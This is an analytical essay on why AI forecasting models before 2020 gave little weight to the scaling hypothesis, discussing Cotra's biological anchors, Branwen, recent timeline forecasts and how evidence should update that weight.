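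Amodei still defends scaling. In the 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law like the ones for pretraining, and asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei answered that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017. His list of what mattered had included an objective such as reaching a goal, so he can count reinforcement learning as more of the same. Progress has also kept to the pace he expected, give or take a year or two, except that coding has gone faster, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. His position is consistent, but a hypothesis that covers every method that improves with compute is much harder to refute than the claim that a larger GPT-3 would be enough.

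Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as joint drivers of progress. It argues that all three will plausibly keep growing at close to their historical rates for five years. This argument doesn't depend on which of them matters most.

Sutskever, who said in 2014 that success was guaranteed, now thinks research ideas matter again. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He thinks models need to learn more efficiently, as people do. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He and Amodei could therefore agree about next year's test scores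 and still disagree about whether general AI needs another idea.

Many supporters of scaling cite Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", but Sutton criticised language models in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that they learn to imitate what people would say, have no goal in the world, and can't discover from the consequences of an action whether it was right. He also objected that they stop learning when training ends. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, much as learning had overtaken hand-built knowledge. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks addresses part of this criticism, because the model learns from the results of its attempts, but it still doesn't let the model keep learning while people use it.

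In 2026, LeCun rejected language models altogether as a path to human-level intelligence. He argued, as he had to Ford in 2018, that people and animals learn how the world works mostly by observing it. In his view, text leaves out much of what they learn this way, and he favours models that learn to predict what will happen in the world.

Sutton and LeCun are talking about abilities that most current tests don't measure, so rising scores don't refute their arguments. But critics made similar arguments about GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later models did many of the things those critics said were missing, so the limits of current models are weak evidence about the limits of their successors. Amodei, Sutskever and LeCun have also each founded a company whose prospects depend partly on his being right.

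### How current forecasts represent capability

Compute has become hard to use in forecasts because developers rarely publish it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting leading models' test scores from either training compute or release date. Their best method used the date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict the test result. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, against 10.5 when they started from compute. When they predicted test results directly, compute did slightly better than the date. The release date is a proxy for both compute and methods.

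With a similar method, they forecast that the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench by January 2026. The best results of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%. They had left out the extra compute that newer models use when answering. This might explain why the Cybench forecast was too low, but not why the SWE-bench forecast was too high.

Other forecasters use METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that horizon, so the two measures largely agree. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) bases its forecast on the horizon, which it assumes doubles every 170 days. At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The forecast then adds perhaps two years for AI to automate research engineering, and another 3 to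 18 months for it to automate the rest of AI research.

A forecaster at Redwood Research lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because 2025 had brought only steady progress. Most ways of getting there before 2028 now seemed to need a new idea big enough to break the trend. The forecast may have assumed too slow a pace, since Cotra's cautious forecasts for software proved far too low in 2026.

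Some models represent capability by how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, expresses this as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, researchers using AI make a year's algorithmic progress in four months, so a sixfold yearly gain would become 6^3, or 216-fold. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gain would be smaller unless training runs also grew. Epoch AI's newsletter reaches the same conclusion and adds that existing models of this feedback omit this dependence on scale, though better data might partly overcome the limit.

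*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, finds that forecasts for general AI from compute-based models and prediction markets now centre on the 2030s, and that the influential models lack independent validation.

Like Hanson's method of extrapolating from past progress, forecasts based on task length or release dates extend a trend without modeling what drives it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) projected that growth in training compute would slow by about 2029, partly because AI chips already took up perhaps 15% of chip factories' capacity and fewer than three more doublings would use all of it. A forecast with compute as an explicit input can allow for that slowdown, but extrapolating from past task lengths assumes that growth continues at the same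 rate.

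## Why input ranges gave the scaling view little weight

Before 2020, most forecast models had no input for the possibility that existing methods would become generally capable if developers scaled them up enough. Users of The Uncertain Future could not express this possibility even by widening every input range. Cotra's 2020 model gave it a probability of about 90%, but she also assumed slow progress in algorithms, and her median date was about 2050. These are two different mistakes, and an explanation for the omission in earlier models may not explain Cotra's late date.

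### No curve to extrapolate

In 2015 nobody had measured how a language model's performance depends on its training compute. Banko and Brill had varied the amount of text on one narrow task, but Hestness and colleagues didn't publish scaling curves for four kinds of task until 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues added compute in January 2020. Earlier estimates of the distance to human performance were not expressed in compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites an extrapolation from networks of about 2012, which suggested that language models needed 10 to 20 more years of research to predict text as well as people do, but a forecaster could not convert those years into FLOP.

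Kaplan's curve let Branwen do the calculation in a footnote. He guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, and the curve implied that halving it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a developer would reach that amount in 2027. If developers waited for better chips and algorithms to cut the cost from about $10 trillion to $1 billion, it would take until 2038. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible, and his figure for human error is rough, but the curve gave him a way to turn an assumption about spending into a date, which forecasters in 2015 lacked.

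The lack of a curve relating scale to performance is the best single explanation for why input ranges gave the scaling view little weight before 2017. It explains much less after 2020. In a 2022 survey, only 17% of language researchers thought scale would solve practically any important problem in their field. Branwen noted in December 2020 that almost no researcher would say publicly what a model with one trillion or ten trillion parameters could do. Researchers had a curve for loss by then, but they couldn't use it to predict which abilities a model would have.

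### Experiments that few people could run

According to Branwen, researchers around 2010 could do leading work on about $1,000 of hardware. A graduate student trained AlexNet in 2012 on a machine worth perhaps $1,500, whereas GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train. Some of GPT-3's abilities, such as three-digit addition, barely appeared in smaller models, so a university group with a small budget could not have discovered that larger models would learn to add.

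People who couldn't afford controlled experiments could collect others' published results, but these came from very different set-ups. Branwen says that Thompson and colleagues tried this in 2020 and got curves that predicted almost nothing.

Measuring the loss curve was much cheaper than training GPT-3. The Baidu experiments took the equivalent of 50 years on one graphics chip, or six months on 100. Some universities could have afforded that, but Branwen thinks academics mostly didn't want to run such experiments. He describes their attitude to large models as disinterest, even disgust and anger, and mocks the argument that the field should favour work that needs little hardware. He relies mainly on his own reading of what researchers published and posted, so he may overstate the hostility.

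Cost also doesn't explain why Google, which had the chips, didn't train such a model first. IBM had reportedly spent more than $5 million on the final version of Deep Blue in the 1990s, so an AI experiment this expensive had a precedent. Most universities could not have built GPT-3, but a forecaster only had to consider that someone else might build it.

### What the believers kept private

Some of the most confident people did not publish their reasons. Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" was an internal document. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), a participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 whose hosts wanted to take seriously the possibility that AI would arrive soon, but not in public, because they feared that others would conclude AI was worth building without also concluding that it was dangerous.

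This is one person's memory, and it doesn't show whether the hosts had evidence that outsiders lacked. The same person said that Open Philanthropy worked closely with the hosts or treated them as senior advisers, yet Open Philanthropy published a median of about 2050 two years later. If its staff heard the private arguments, they were not persuaded to adopt an early date.

Some OpenAI staff were also unconvinced. In an interview that *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI recalled that some colleagues had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end before the company used it to play the video game Dota 2. They were surprised that existing methods worked so well at a large enough scale. Secrecy may have hidden how confident a few people were, but outsiders could read about some of the evidence by the end of 2018, including the Dota project, the Baidu curves and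 OpenAI's figures on training compute.

### Failed optimism, and surveys without mechanisms

Forecasters also had reason to distrust early dates. Moravec's 1978 forecast had proved far too early, and Japan's fifth-generation project had achieved little. Branwen recalls eminent researchers warning between 2014 and 2016 that hype might cause another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest.

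These failures are weak evidence about scale, because the failed projects had not tried it. By Moravec's count, typical AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS for thirty years, and the fifth-generation project built machines for logic. Anyone who generalised from the failures should also have doubted that researchers would soon find a missing idea. Generalising this way would lower the chance of early AI on every account of how it might arrive, without making the scaling hypothesis less likely relative to the other accounts.

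Survey questions in the 2010s were about when general AI would arrive and almost never about what would produce it, so modellers could not look up a weight for the scaling view. The 17% support for that view in 2022 suggests that earlier support would also have been low. The 2022 question was strongly worded, and a milder one might have drawn more support, but an earlier survey would probably still not have found a majority. The lack of survey data is therefore unlikely to be why modellers gave the scaling view little weight.

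### Algorithmic progress as a single number

Cotra's model gave the compute requirement a range of many orders of magnitude, but it used a fixed rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. Hobbhahn argued in 2022 (quoted in Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*) that using single values for this rate and for the fall in the price of compute probably made the model overconfident. He would have preferred distributions that could change over time.

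But most of his criticism concerned the values themselves. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every 1.3 to 1.6 years, rather than Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years. He thought transformers were improving faster than the image networks she had relied on, and that she had left out better software for AI chips and the help that AI systems would give to researchers. He also assumed that a transformative model would need about a third as many operations per second as a brain, rather than Cotra's ten times as many. Together with new anchor weights and some smaller changes, these values gave his median of 2036.

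With more aggressive inputs, the median was 2032, and about 15% of the probability fell before 2025. Hobbhahn described this 15% as the possibility that transformers trained with ten times more compute, plus some engineering, would be enough for transformative AI. Developers have since gone well past that increase in compute without producing it. His version still used fixed halving times, and he widened his personal forecast by hand to account for the uncertainty he had criticised Cotra for leaving out.

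Using a range for the rate of algorithmic progress would have changed the forecast. The simplified calculation from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor gives 2040 if algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and 2032 if they become three times as efficient each year. A forecaster who gave the faster rate a 25% chance would therefore have given 2032 a 25% chance.

Cotra's model also limited how much algorithms could ever improve on their 2020 level. The limits, which a commenter on Yudkowsky's post reprinted, were a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor, and up to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they reach a thousandfold gain in just over six years. After that only physical compute grows, so the simplified calculation gives 2038 instead of the 2032 it would give without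 the limit. Correcting the rate without raising the limit would therefore have moved the forecast by only two years.

She had some evidence for a faster rate, since the OpenAI paper she relied on also reported faster gains for some transformers and reinforcement-learning systems, as a reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out. Another reader asked whether there was any reason to expect exponential improvement at all, and someone replied that an S-curve looks exponential until it nears its limit. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that one change of architecture supplied most of a decade's gains, no smooth curve describes those gains well.

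Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them. But Alexander reports that her model gave less than a 10% chance of AI by about 2030, which he estimates is the typical forecast in 2026.

### Did the date come first?

In 2025, a commenter recalled that other inputs to Cotra's framework gave a date of around 2030. Yudkowsky responded by asking why the framework's users didn't admit that "the intuition comes first and then you hunt around for parameters you like". A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, blamed the institution, arguing that any bureaucracy can obtain a 169-page report that doesn't shock it, even from a sincere author. Alexander had noted in *Biological Anchors* that Open Philanthropy called Cotra's report informal, although it was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants.

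A reader of Alexander's 2026 review suggested that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. As evidence, the reader pointed to her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her, though she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom with that input. Only one suitable study existed, and he thought rounding its rate up would still have left her date far too late. The simplified calculation partly supports him. The study's 16-month halving time, used without adjustment, gives 2036, and a 12-month halving time gives 2035. Cotra's caution made her date about four years later, but using the study's rate could not have moved it to 2031. The reader replied that she had found several other inputs to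 change in 2022, which is true, so she did have room to adjust the result.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the model's 2020 results were roughly close to her overall view at the time, and that no other way of thinking about the question gave her strong reason to doubt them. The match is consistent with her having tuned the model to her intuition, but also with her having built the model and then believed it. She added that her personal probabilities "bounced around quite a lot", which would have made it difficult to tune the model to them.

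Several other facts count against institutional pressure:

- Davidson's report, which gave an earlier date, came out about two months after ChatGPT. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that such reports took more than a year, so Open Philanthropy must have supported the work before early dates became popular.
- Another commenter believed that most of its spending on AI safety was aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than its published estimates suggested.
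- The year 2050 was not obviously the safe choice. Some people in the same circles expected AI later, and the average among Ford's interviewees was 2099.

Forecasters can also reject a model's result on intuition without changing its inputs. Barnett did this with his own model, which gave an early date for human-level language models. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he conceded that he should perhaps have trusted that date.

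Small biases are hard to detect because they look like ordinary error. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* considers an estimate made by multiplying five quantities, each wrong by about a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four to five. If all five errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 32. Alexander says Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction. Tuning the inputs to reach a chosen date could cause that, but so could chance, or a cautious habit applied to every input. The available evidence doesn't show that she chose the date first. A dated copy of the inputs, saved before anyone had seen the result, would test this better.

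### The case for a low weight

Branwen, now one of the scaling hypothesis's best-known supporters, was "highly skeptical" of it when he first became interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, and it reminded him of numerology. He later wrote that he had been wrong, but that researchers at the time had no general algorithm they could give more compute. He says the hypothesis became more plausible from 2010 onward. In 2010, everyone who believed in deep learning would have fitted in a moderate-sized conference room, and the networks people knew about then had one or two million parameters and read handwritten digits.

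The strong scaling hypothesis depends on having a method to scale, and in 2010 nobody could point to one with confidence. Theorists had already described algorithms, such as AIXI, that solve the problem of intelligence in principle but might need a computer larger than the universe. Forecasters therefore couldn't derive a date just from the claim that some method would work with enough compute.

The early believers didn't agree on a method either. Moravec preferred specialised learning systems for robots, and Legg guessed that deep belief networks might fill the role of the cortex. A funder who had followed either of them in 2010 would have scaled something other than a transformer trained on text. Branwen thinks that recurrent networks, an older design that includes the LSTM, would probably have worked too, at a higher cost, but nobody had shown this in 2010.

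Suppose twenty groups of researchers were each certain of a different route to general AI, and exactly one was right. An observer who couldn't tell them apart should have given each a 5% chance. When one group succeeded, its members would look far-sighted and the observer foolish, even though 5% was the right estimate given what the observer knew. Similarly, one participant in the 2025 discussion argued that even the clearest and most detailed account available can be unlikely, so adding it to a forecast should not change the total much.

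People also tend to remember only the believers who proved right. Branwen lists Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei as the "diehard" exceptions of 2010, and writes "all honor to the fanatics". He chose these names in 2020, after GPT-3, and doesn't list people who were just as certain about logic machines or brain scans. His comparison with genetics has the same weakness. A few geneticists expected very large samples to reveal how genes influence complex traits, and they were right although most experts doubted it. A forecaster deciding how much weight to give confident minorities would also need to count the ones that were wrong.

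Later events may again change which forecasters appear to have been right. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, and argued that if such dates prove much too early, Cotra will deserve some credit for having resisted them.

These arguments strongly support giving the scaling view a low weight in 2010, but they had weakened by 2019. Researchers then had the transformer, measured curves for four kinds of task, and a language model that attempted several tasks without being trained for any of them. They could still reasonably doubt that scale would be enough. But even in 2010 the arguments justified a small weight rather than none, and the weight in most forecasting models was zero.

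### How two results change a weight

The difference between a small weight and none matters because evidence can raise only the former. Suppose a forecaster gives the scaling view a weight w, and an experiment then produces a result that had probability a if scaling is right and b if it is not. The new weight is

w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

In an invented case with w = 10%, a = 80% and b = 20%, the new weight is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 64%. The table applies these weights to the earlier example, in which enough compute arrives in 12 years and the missing idea has a 2% chance of arriving each year.

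| What the forecaster has seen | Weight on scaling | Median wait | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 29 years | 34% |
| One result | 31% | 16 years | 49% |
| Two independent results | 64% | 12 years | 73% |
| Two partly dependent results | 40% | 12 years | 56% |
| Two results that always occur together | 31% | 16 years | 49% |

In the partly dependent case, the first success makes the second more likely whichever view is right. In the table, the assumed chance of a second success after the first is 90% if scaling is right and 60% if it isn't. In the last row, the second success is certain after the first, so it adds no evidence.

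GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not independent results, because the same company built both with nearly the same design and trained them on similar text. If the tests happened to suit programs that predict text, both models would do well even if scale did not lead to general ability. Treating the two models as independent therefore exaggerates the case for scaling, and counting every improved test score as separate evidence would exaggerate it much more. The median can fail to show the effect of dependence. It is 12 years whether the results are treated as independent or partly dependent, but the chance of arrival within 15 years differs by 17 percentage points.

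Starting at 1% instead of 10%, two independent results raise the weight to 14%. Starting at zero, it stays at zero whatever happens.

The answer also depends on a and b, which are matters of judgement. Someone who held the breakthrough view might have expected larger models to pass the test anyway, and put b at 60%. One success would then raise the scaling view's weight only from 10% to 13%. Forecasters need to write down their values before the test, because once the result is known, either side can choose values that leave its opinion unchanged.

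### A branch with a stated test

A modeller could have done this in 2019 without foreseeing GPT-3. After GPT-2, for example, they could have given scaling a 10% weight and chosen to test whether a language model 100 times larger would solve more than half of two-digit additions from examples in the prompt. With the same 80% and 20% chances of success, passing would raise the weight to 31%, while failing would lower it to about 3% and lengthen the median wait to 33 years. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and, given examples, got all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test right.

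That test is easy to pick in hindsight, but a modeller in 2019 might have chosen one that GPT-3 failed, such as reversing the letters of a word. Choosing several tests in advance would have reduced that risk, if the modeller accounted for how the results depended on each other. In 2020, Branwen asked sceptics which task and which number would change their minds. Believers could likewise have said how large a model would have to fail the tests before they abandoned the hypothesis.

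A separate branch for the scaling view still needs evidence. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* imagines an economist who predicts 2.5% growth, but whose low estimate assumes the return of Christ and whose high estimate assumes that aliens share their technology. The extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister who saw them would doubt the rest of the forecast too. Adding the scaling view with a weight of 10% would have been little better, unless the modeller explained the number and said what would change it.

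Some modellers may prefer to give no number. One commenter on that post was asked in 2015 to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions led to estimates that differed more than a thousandfold, so the commenter explained this to readers and published a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each. A flowchart for AI in 2015 could have included a path on which existing methods kept improving with scale. A funder or government could have used it to see what to watch for, but anyone who needed a probability for a particular year would still have had to choose how much weight to give each path.
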